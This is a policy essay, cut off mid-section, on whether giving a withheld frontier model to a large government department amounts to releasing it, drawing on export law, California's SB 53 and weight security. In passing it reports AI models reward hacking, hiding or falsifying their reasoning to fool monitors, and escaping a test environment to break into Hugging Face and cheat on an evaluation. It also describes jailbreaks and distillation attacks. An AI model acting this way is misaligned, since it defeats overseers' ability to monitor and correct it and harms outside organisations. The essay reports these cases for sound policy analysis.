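# Does government-wide use of a withheld frontier AI model amount to releasing it?

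## What it means to withhold or release an AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most people use these models as online products open to anyone with an account, and making a model available this way is what people ordinarily mean by "releasing" it. In 2026 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their strongest models or kept them from the public. Governments also want strong models, and a defence ministry may most want the model that its developer worries about most.

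Suppose that a developer refuses to sell a model to the public because it can find and exploit security holes in widely used software, and that the state then gives the model to a department of three million soldiers, civilian officials and contractors. Nobody outside the department has an account, and the developer still calls the model unreleased. But the developer did not choose these users. Some of them will be careless with passwords, a few will be dishonest, and very likely at least one will be working for a foreign intelligence service. Whether the developer is still withholding anything depends a good deal on what it was trying to keep back, and why.

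### Weights, queries and safeguards

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, step by step until its outputs improve. California's legislature defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs turn into outputs, according to the text published by CounselStack. After training, the weights are stored in a file. Anyone who copies the file onto powerful enough computers can run the model without its developer, change it, and copy it again.

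A frontier model costs far more to train than to copy. The California legislature defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting fine-tuning as well as the original run. Ten thousand processors, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. A thief who copies the file containing the finished model's weights gets the model without having to train it, which is why security staff guard the weights more closely than anything else about a model.

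Most users have only query access. They send a request through a web page or an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another) to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and they get an answer back. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can log it, refuse it, or close the account it came from.

Safeguards limit which of a model's capabilities users can access. Training can make a model refuse certain requests. Separate programs called classifiers can scan requests and answers and block those about, say, attack code. Staff can investigate suspicious accounts. The classifiers and staff are not part of the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them, and can gradually remove the refusals through further training.

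So a developer can keep back quite different things and call the result "unreleased".

A developer can keep a model's weights and still release most of the model's usefulness by selling queries, which is the normal arrangement for closed commercial models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, pointed out that the weights and training data of American frontier models stay in the United States while cloud services, and other companies' products built on them, make the capabilities available worldwide.

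A developer can also keep outsiders from using a model at all. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with little supervision), and the company had no plans to release it.

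A company can also withhold only the version of a model with fewer safeguards. Mondaq's *License To Model* described Anthropic's Fable 5, which went on public offer in June 2026, as essentially the restricted model Mythos with guardrails for public use. The strength of the guardrails separates the public model from the restricted one, so someone who gets around them (a "jailbreak") has much of the restricted model, although nobody released it. Another company's report of such a jailbreak led the US to restrict both models that June. According to Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and argued that other models on the market would do the same things.

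For the department of three million, the answer depends on what the developer withheld. If the developer withheld only the weights, and the department sends queries like everybody else, the department is one more customer and its use raises little question of release. If the developer withheld the version with fewer safeguards, and the department gets that version, then three million people have accounts for a model that the public can't use.

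Release comes in degrees. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues that developers could let people use a capable system through an interface the developer controls, instead of handing over the software. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out a scale that runs from fully closed systems, through hosted and query access, to fully open ones. Such a scale sorts systems mainly by how people reach them, so it is less helpful when access is strictly controlled but a very large number of people have it, as in a large government rollout.

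In the sense relevant to government use, releasing a model means making it available to people whom the holder has not individually chosen and cannot effectively supervise. The holder is whoever controls access, which may be the developer, the state, or both. De facto release is access that is formally restricted but still has the main effects of release.

### Why a developer holds a model back

The most familiar reason to withhold a model is the risk of misuse by outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that Astra's cyberattack capabilities had reached the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework, the company's own document on dangerous capabilities. A developer who withholds a model on these grounds is worried about a small number of bad people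 in a large population. A government department knows its employees' names and has vetted many of them, and the state can prosecute them, so three million employees are surely less dangerous than three million strangers. How much less dangerous is an empirical question, and vetting does not stop an outsider from using an employee's stolen password.

Theft by rivals is a separate worry. A competitor or a foreign state that obtains the weights gets the result of the whole training run. Even without the weights, it may learn a good deal by training its own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. Hoefer mentions reports that the American restrictions of June 2026 came partly from a fear that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might distil it. The account rests on a single source, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised the issue with it, so it is weak evidence that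 this happened, though it does illustrate the fear. A department that runs the model on its own machines creates new copies of the weights. Sending queries to the developer's servers does not, but it requires new accounts, and somebody could collect answers through any of them.

Keeping a lead is a motive that is harder to see from outside. A model that speeds up its owner's research is worth more to the owner if competitors lack it. Anthropic gave an ordinary explanation for Model 2, which is that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and that may well be the full explanation. Still, the company benefits from using the model in its own coding while nobody else does, and an outsider who looks only at the result cannot tell whether the company withheld the model out of caution or to keep an advantage. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* described the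 choice of who gets frontier models as a new form of power. It also expressed unease about the alternatives, since a government that forces a company to sell to its competitors creates other problems.

When this last motive applies, government use ends the developer's monopoly and gives the state a share of the advantage. The public and rival firms still get none of it, unless those firms are contractors for the department using the model. A state that cared only about its lead over other states could give the model to its entire workforce and still count the withholding as a success, as long as there was no serious leak.

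Another possibility is that nobody can reliably control the model, in which case the users' honesty matters much less. If a model may act against its instructions, a vetted and loyal official who connects it to a network creates roughly the same problem as anyone else would, and possibly a bigger one because of what is on that network.

### The debate of November 2026

This worry about control became public in some detail on 24 November 2026, when Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their internal models. The sources said these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had become difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests.

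Her sources traced the trouble to reinforcement learning and to difficulties with monitoring. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is behind much of the recent gain in ability, but it also rewards cheating, including getting around guardrails, whenever cheating scores higher. To monitor models, researchers had relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The most advanced internal models write out less of it, and according to the sources some have given no visible reasoning at all or a false account that would satisfy a human monitor.

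People at both companies, and researchers elsewhere, were therefore debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models to the public and use them only internally. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Others wanted the companies to keep their strongest models internal and share some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which summarised the report, added the researchers' caution that internal testing and use also carry risks.

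The sources are anonymous, and the claims about hidden reasoning came without published tests that outsiders could check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the article included no executive's response to the employees' fear that profit would take priority over safety. However, more than two dozen people is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company's reply disputed the general picture. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

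An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models as well as what it releases, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

A 2026 hack supports that reply. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI acknowledged that two of its unreleased models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The models harmed another company while they were still internal, with no customer involved and no account stolen by a criminal.

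The reply also gives reason to worry about government use. The laboratory had trouble running its own model even with the people who built it. A department with three million users has far more systems to connect the model to and probably far fewer people who understand it. Much of the political reaction to the Axios report nevertheless focused on release. Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that companies should not release technology that they cannot control. Most people would agree, but read literally, her argument does not cover the department, because giving it the model is not formally a release.

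### Where American law draws the line

The Export Administration Regulations define "release" differently from everyday usage. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these rules to control the export of goods, software and technology. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone exchanges such material with a foreign person in speech or writing. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

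Under this definition, transfers between people in the United States are not exports if the recipient is not a foreign person, and the number of recipients does not matter. A developer could give a model to three million citizens in the country without exporting it, but could make a deemed export by showing controlled source code to one visiting foreign engineer.

Two narrower provisions also bear on government use. Anyone who passes on a password or key, knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation as they would to pass on the technology itself. Sending an unclassified file abroad is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country. The rules depend more on who can read the material than on who has the file.

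It is less clear how the regulations apply to AI models. In January 2025 the Bureau created a classification for certain model weights, number 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule, and a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of it, including the weights classification (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Removing the classification did not take weights outside the regulations, which generally cover items in the United States, with exceptions such as published software. But an item can be subject to the regulations without requiring a licence.

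Query access was long easier to classify, because the Bureau took the view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving technology or source code, is not an export. On 12 June 2026, however, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos or Fable to any foreign person. The order applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, found two things new in the order: Commerce treated API access as a controlled release, and it apparently treated the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

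The lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Bureau authority over remote access, which would have little point if the Bureau already had it. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada also sued. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal left open Hoefer's question from two weeks earlier about whether the thing exported is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability.

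In November the Bureau issued a related rule restricting the use of advanced chips in data centres that provide significant remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity is outside the regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant policy shift. Twice in one year, American officials moved towards treating remote use as something like a transfer. Both steps were concerned with foreigners, and neither applies to a citizen working in a federal agency.

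California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses the verb "deploy", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as letting a third party use, change or copy a frontier model, or build it into other programs. A single third party of any nationality is enough, but making the model available mainly so that the third party can develop or evaluate it does not count.

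A federal department that uses a model for its daily work is, on a plain reading, a third party, so supplying the model to it would be deployment even if the public never got access. If the model were new, the developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when supplying it, which would make it hard to hand over an unannounced model quietly. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates) would have to include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer could redact passages for national security, but it would have to describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as national security allowed.

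SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of "catastrophic risk", but it does not exclude government customers from its definition of "deploy". Catastrophic risk otherwise covers foreseeable contributions to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The exemption would seem to cover a lawful military operation that uses the model. It would not obviously cover an employee who sells access or a model that escapes its users' control, since neither is lawful activity of the government.

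SB 53 also covers models that a developer never deploys. Large developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model extensively inside the company, how they protect unreleased weights, and how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The statute places no corresponding duty on an agency that uses a model it didn't develop.

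The table sets out how supply to an agency would probably fare under the two regimes.

| Arrangement | Export Administration Regulations | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff, all US citizens in the United States, test the model | No export | No deployment, if evaluation is the main purpose |
| The same staff use the model by query for their daily work | No export | Deployment |
| The agency runs the weights on its own machines in the United States, with citizens only | No export | Deployment |
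| A foreign national on a contractor's staff in the United States uses it by query | No export on the Bureau's older advice; a release on the reasoning of the June 2026 letter | Deployment, whatever the person's nationality |
| The agency takes the weights, unencrypted, to a base abroad | Export, though not necessarily one that needs a licence | Deployment already, and the move makes no difference |

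The definitions in SB 53 and the export rules are too coarse to settle whether a government rollout amounts to release. Under SB 53, a pilot with twenty analysts and a rollout to three million people are both deployments. Under the export rules, neither is an export as long as all the users are citizens and stay in the country. Neither definition depends on whether anyone monitors the users.

### Five questions

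A more useful test has to look at the people and at what they can do. These questions cover most of it:

1. Who can use the model?
2. What can they do with it?
3. Can the holder see the use?
4. Can the holder withdraw access?
5. Can users pass the capability on?

The question of who can use the model is about how users are selected as much as how many there are. When Commerce first relaxed its restrictions, on 26 June 2026, it let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The partners were organisations, and whoever picks an organisation usually hasn't picked the people in it and may not know how many there are. Developers can also know little about their own customers. Anthropic, for example, could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals.

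What users can do with a model depends on which version they get and what they can connect it to. They can do much more with a model that has fewer safeguards and can run programs and log in to other systems than with a guarded model that only answers questions. Two departments may therefore be able to do very different things with a model of the same name.

Seeing how a model is used requires somebody to read the logs, or run software that does, and to be able to recognise misuse among millions of legitimate requests. In government, the developer and the agency may both hold the model but see different parts of its use. The developer may see nothing inside a classified network while the agency sees everything, or the agency may rely on the developer to monitor use and later find out that nobody did.

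Query access and weights differ most in how easily they can be withdrawn. A developer can cut off query access quickly, if clumsily, but nobody can take back a copied file of weights. After the order of 12 June, Anthropic cut off every user of both models because it could not separate out the foreign users at short notice. Even with query access, once a department has built its daily work around a model, switching it off remains technically possible but becomes very hard to order.

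A user can pass the capability on by lending a password, collecting the model's answers to train another model, copying the weights if they can access them, or sharing something the model produced. For example, someone who has never had an account can use a working attack program that the model wrote.

The answers should not be added up like a score. The developer of a commercial chatbot can monitor its use and withdraw access fairly well, but the chatbot is still released because anybody can sign up. Selection and supervision determine whether access counts as release. The version of the model, the power to withdraw it and the ease of passing it on determine how much harm the release can do and how much of it anyone can undo. The reason for withholding also matters, because a developer that fears theft will look first at the copies of the model, while one that doubts its control over the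 model will look first at the systems the model can reach.

If the three million government users query the guarded version and someone competent reads the logs, the developer gives up little control and may be offering no more than it already sells to the public. But if they get the version with fewer safeguards, on a network that neither the developer nor any central office can monitor, a developer that withheld the model for fear of misuse has kept back little except public access.

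## What can get out under each kind of access

Five things can get out of a department that uses a withheld model: the weights, use of the model through somebody's account, the model's outputs, enough of those outputs to train an imitation, and the model's own actions on outside systems. The last may happen without anyone stealing or leaking anything. Each requires a different kind of access, and a control that works against one may do nothing about the others.

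### The weights

To copy the weights, a thief needs access to the computers that store them, either by working on those computers or by breaking in.

The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why a model's weights are worth stealing. It cited a cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

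RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for their report. It describes 38 distinct lines of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, one co-author's firm. The report also defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, level 1 holds off amateurs, level 3 holds off cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for an organisation that a state has made a priority target.

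A department that runs a withheld model on its own machines has to worry about insiders and foreign states, so it should probably accept nothing below level 3 and would want level 5. Level 5 is still more of an aim than an established practice. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres, defines it as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hackers, so even the top level doesn't guarantee protection.

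The size of the weights file helps the defender because a larger file takes longer to copy out. A model with a trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) a second moves that in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes about 9 days, and a security team has a much better chance of noticing it. The host, meaning whoever runs the computers that hold the weights, can therefore make theft easier to detect by capping the rate at which data leaves those computers.

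However, the cap can't be lower than what the users need, so a very large rollout weakens it even if every user is honest. Suppose each user receives 100 kilobytes of text a day. Twenty analysts would need 2 megabytes a day, and stealing the weights at that rate would take more than a thousand years. Three million users would need 300 gigabytes a day, an average of about 28 megabits a second, and a thief who had all of that capacity would get the weights out in a little over three days. A real thief would have to go more slowly to hide among the legitimate answers, and the host could inspect what leaves as well as measure it.

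A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the host has to control who can enter the building and what maintenance staff can do there. RAND noted that most uses of a model don't require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a host can put them behind an interface that runs the model and resists copying.

RAND's levels rate only how well weights are protected. RAND left the misuse of legitimate APIs out of scope, so a department could reach level 5 even if an outsider were using the model every day.

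### Shared and stolen accounts

An outsider who only wants to use the model needs a working login or an API key (the code that identifies a customer's program to the model's servers). An employee can lend, sell or lose either.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers abuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes how suspected affiliates of a criminal group stole AI keys in several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another break-in, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so three weeks is a very long time for a stolen key to keep working.

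This is the easiest of the five leaks to stop, because closing the account immediately ends the outsider's use. Closing it does not undo what the outsider has already done or recover what they have already collected. Somebody also has to notice the outsider first, which is harder when two people share a login, because the log shows one name for both.

The company found no criminal use of Mythos in any of these cases. The stolen keys gave access to models that anyone can buy, with the ordinary safeguards on. A stolen government login for a version with fewer safeguards would be worth much more than those keys. Outsiders gained access to Mythos through a vendor in 2026.

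A department has some advantages over a commercial seller in preventing unauthorized access. It can refuse logins from any machine it does not own and require a physical token as well as a password. If the model is on a closed network, a stolen password is nearly useless to someone who cannot reach that network. Outsiders also cannot sign up for accounts, as they can with a commercial seller. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one resale network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. But a department cannot keep the number of accounts small if its policy is to give everyone an account.

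### Outputs

A department might want a model that finds security holes because it produces lists of them. The person who runs the search gets the list without needing special access, and so does everyone they send it to.

A cap on outgoing data is useless here because it protects only what is large, and an output can be small and still extremely valuable. Suppose the list describes 500 flaws at 2 kilobytes each. It would total 1 megabyte, a millionth of the size of the weights, and would get out in under a second at 10 megabits a second. If the host slowed the connection to an impractical 1,000 bits a second, the weights would take about 250 years to get out, but the list would take 2.2 hours.

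*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, adapts the 2024 framework to the know-how that goes into building AI systems. They note that some of this know-how can leave through a brief conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen, so cyber controls alone are not enough. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which few people hold any complete piece of knowledge and those who work on one piece do not see the others. At the higher levels of protection this becomes burdensome, with isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

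Their subject was know-how, but the comparison seems fair. A person can memorise the description of one software flaw, and that description is useful to someone who has never used the model. Giving everyone access makes compartmentalisation harder. A department can do so and still keep the most sensitive results within small teams only if it also controls which users can get the model to produce such results.

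Nobody can recall an output once someone has read it, but some outputs lose their value. A leaked description of a software flaw is worth much less once the software's maker patches the flaw and its customers install the patch. This works only if the department tells the maker about the flaw. A department gives up this remedy for as long as it keeps flaws secret for its own operations, as American agencies did with flaws behind some hacking tools that later leaked. A leaked method for making a pathogen has no equivalent fix.

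### Imitations trained on the answers

Protecting a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because a rival needs only query access to collect the many answers it would train its own model on. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting loss of performance as minimal.

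Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February 2026 it disclosed campaigns by three Chinese companies, which together made over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it disclosed more in September. The table gives its counts for individual companies.

| Company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
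| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |

The five later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the totals cover different periods. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If an exchange averaged 5 kilobytes of text, that peak would need about 1.4 megabits a second, so a data cap that delays the transfer of the weights by nine days would not slow it.

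OpenAI has also reported distillation, and Anthropic credits it with drawing attention to the issue since early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that began by the first week of July and targeted its models' protected reasoning, which users do not normally see. The operators manipulated the model through its ordinary interface, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency also issued an alert on 8 September that named six Chinese companies, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

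It is much less clear how much the imitators gained. Counts of exchanges measure the imitators' effort, and the American companies that publish them have a commercial interest in the subject. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before adding restrictions. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits very uneven: a company without its own training process for a skill can improve massively by distilling a leader in it, but most distillation is rather benign use of a model to clean up and refine existing data.

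For a withheld model, the uneven case is the worrying one, because a rival may want a single dangerous skill and care little about the rest. For example, Anthropic reported that Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, the guarded public model, and gave up when the safeguards made its results worse. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Zhipu went on to release GLM-5.3 with open weights. An American standards body assessed it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and nobody outside the company can say how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from distillation. No American company can withdraw GLM-5.3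 now that its weights are public, and the safeguards of an original model do not carry over to a copy.

The same report is somewhat reassuring about restricted access. All the campaigns since February targeted generally available models, and Anthropic observed no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Keeping the public out may have worked, but the rivals may also have had easier targets, or a small operation through legitimate accounts may have gone unseen. If Zhipu chose its targets by how weak their safeguards were, a government version with fewer safeguards and three million accounts would be an attractive target.

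Defences have improved quickly. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable training material. One is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. It wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it checks, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also restricts editing the conversation around the reasoning for every API account on Mythos 5.2, including those of trusted customers. These figures are the company's own measurements, made soon after the change. A 90% cut to a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February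 disclosure made in total.

Attackers can also get around the account controls by obtaining logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that foreign actors buy these logs. A department that monitors its users has to keep such logs. If three million users made ten exchanges a day, the archive would exceed Alibaba's harvest in about five days. It would be less useful for distillation, because officials ask about their own work and the logs may not include the model's full reasoning. But a thief could copy it all at once, without sending any queries that a classifier could block.

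### What the model does by itself

The risks described so far involve people taking something. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with its own tools and logins, can do harm outside the department even if nothing the department wanted to protect gets out.

OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, even though OpenAI had already restricted who could use them about as tightly as any government could. Restricting users limits who can give an agent instructions, but the agent's connections and permissions determine what it can reach.

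Research on internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own models before or instead of release, had raised the issue earlier. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that models used only inside a company are the least transparent to outside researchers, and that strong economic and strategic incentives may quickly lead to more of them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that internal use tends to differ from public use in the model's configuration, its privileged access to other systems, and the higher stakes of its work. If an agent can call on other AI systems and change the code they depend on, no single check, such as a filter on requests or a periodic audit, captures the whole risk. Most legal duties apply only when a developer releases a system.

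These arguments concern AI companies and apply only partly to government. Most officials do not run training experiments, and a model that drafts memos for a person to read has little opportunity to attack anyone. But all three differences could also appear in a government rollout. The department may get a version with fewer safeguards, connect it to networks that outsiders never touch, and use it for military or intelligence work. A classified network gets even less outside scrutiny than a company's laboratory.

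An operator can stop an agent if somebody notices in time and has the authority to do it, but the department cannot undo a break-in at another organisation or recall whatever the agent sent there. A data cap helps little, because commands are short pieces of text. Limits on the agent's permissions and connections are more useful. The department can give each agent access only to the systems its task requires, and have a person approve any action that reaches outside. Cutting the network off from the internet protects outsiders but leaves everything on the network exposed to the agent.

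### Users, administrators and hosts

The people inside a deployment fall into three groups. Ordinary users send requests and may start agents. Administrators create accounts, set limits, decide what agents connect to, and can usually read the logs. The host's staff run the computers that hold the weights and may work for the developer, a cloud company, or the department.

Adding another million ordinary users barely changes who can copy the weights, though a thief can hide in the extra traffic. It also adds a million logins to steal and a million people who can pass on outputs. Adding a second host creates another copy of the weights, even if it adds no users. The table shows what each group could let out, intentionally or by accident.

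| What gets out | Ordinary users | Administrators | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Nothing, unless they break into the host's systems | Nothing, unless they also manage the machines that store the file | The whole file, unless the system resists copying; nobody can recall it |
| Use by outsiders | Their own login, until somebody closes it | New accounts and keys, or one login that opens many | Use of the model that bypasses the account system and its logs |
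| Outputs | Their own results and whatever colleagues send them | The results of many users, through the logs | Anything that passes through the machines unencrypted |
| Answers for an imitation | As many as their limits allow, and more if several accounts work together | The whole archive of logs | All the traffic, possibly including the model's hidden reasoning |
| The model's own actions | An agent with the user's permissions | Agents with wider permissions or connections than they need | Agents that can reach outside networks the host failed to close off |

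## How adoption mandates bring AI models into agencies

Since 2025 the American government has been trying to get as many of its staff as possible to use AI models routinely. After an order to adopt AI, an agency still has to buy a model, an official has to accept the security risk of running it, and staff need logins to a platform that offers it. Once an agency has done this for commercial models, a withheld model could in principle reach its staff the same way.

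### What the orders require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. In one of them, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), OMB director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI and set deadlines over the following year. Most of the deadlines concern officials and documents. For example, every agency has to name a chief AI officer, and the larger ones have to publish an AI strategy. None of the deadlines requires an agency to give a model to a certain number of people.

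The strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, and stop using it if they cannot meet the minimum standards. Whether the rules apply depends on how the agency uses the model's answers, and hardly at all on what other people could do with the model. The rules cover an official who lets a mediocre model decide benefit claims, but may well not cover an analyst who uses a far more dangerous model to search software for security holes. M-25-21 also excludes AI that is a component of a national security system, which is where a government would probably most want to use a withheld model.

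Agencies must share their custom-developed AI code, including models and weights, with the rest of the government, whether they built the code or bought it. This duty does not extend to the weights of a developer's withheld commercial model, because that model is not custom-developed for an agency. The duty might apply if an agency paid for its own specially trained version, but the agency would still have good grounds to refuse, because Vought made exceptions for contractual limits, legal restrictions and identifiable risks to national security.

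The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI in a timely and cost-effective way. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on both memoranda, agencies should use American products as much as possible, and accountability for AI should follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. A much more capable model therefore does not automatically get a stricter review than the weaker one it replaces.

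The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, comes closest to a general promise of access. According to *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders to Promote Innovation*, the plan calls for giving federal employees access to frontier language models and training in their use. It covers all employees whose work could benefit, according to *AI Action Plan*, an encyclopaedia entry on the document. That could be nearly anyone with a desk job, and the term "frontier" also fits a withheld model. However, McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals.

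The Pentagon's order is more forceful. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the department could not work with models that are months or years old, and directed its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release".

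GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported this as a mandate to get the latest models to warfighters within 30 days. The actual wording is a little weaker. It requires the office to make 30-day deployment possible and buyers to treat that as a primary criterion when they choose future models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), written for defence contractors, also describes the requirement as a directive to set up a schedule. On either reading, the 30 days begin with public release, so they never begin for a model that its developer never releases.

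The table lists the main duties. Its dates for M-25-21 and for the contract language count forward from the day of each memorandum.

| Instrument | Who has to act | What they have to do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | All covered agencies | Name a chief AI officer | 2 June 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Larger agencies | Convene an AI governance board | 2 July 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Larger agencies | Publish an AI strategy | 30 September 2025 |
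| M-25-21 | All covered agencies | Update internal IT, data and security policies; they "should" also write a policy on generative AI | 29 December 2025 |
| M-25-21 | Agencies with high-impact AI | Document the minimum safeguards or stop the use | 3 April 2026 |
| M-25-22 | Agencies buying AI | Buy quickly and competitively, and favour American products | At each purchase |
| AI Action Plan | Federal agencies | Give access and training to staff whose work could benefit | Not binding |
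| Pentagon strategy | Chief Digital and AI Office | Arrange for vendors' latest models to be deployable | Within 30 days of each public release |
| Pentagon strategy | Under secretary for acquisition | Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | 8 July 2026 |

### Buying the models

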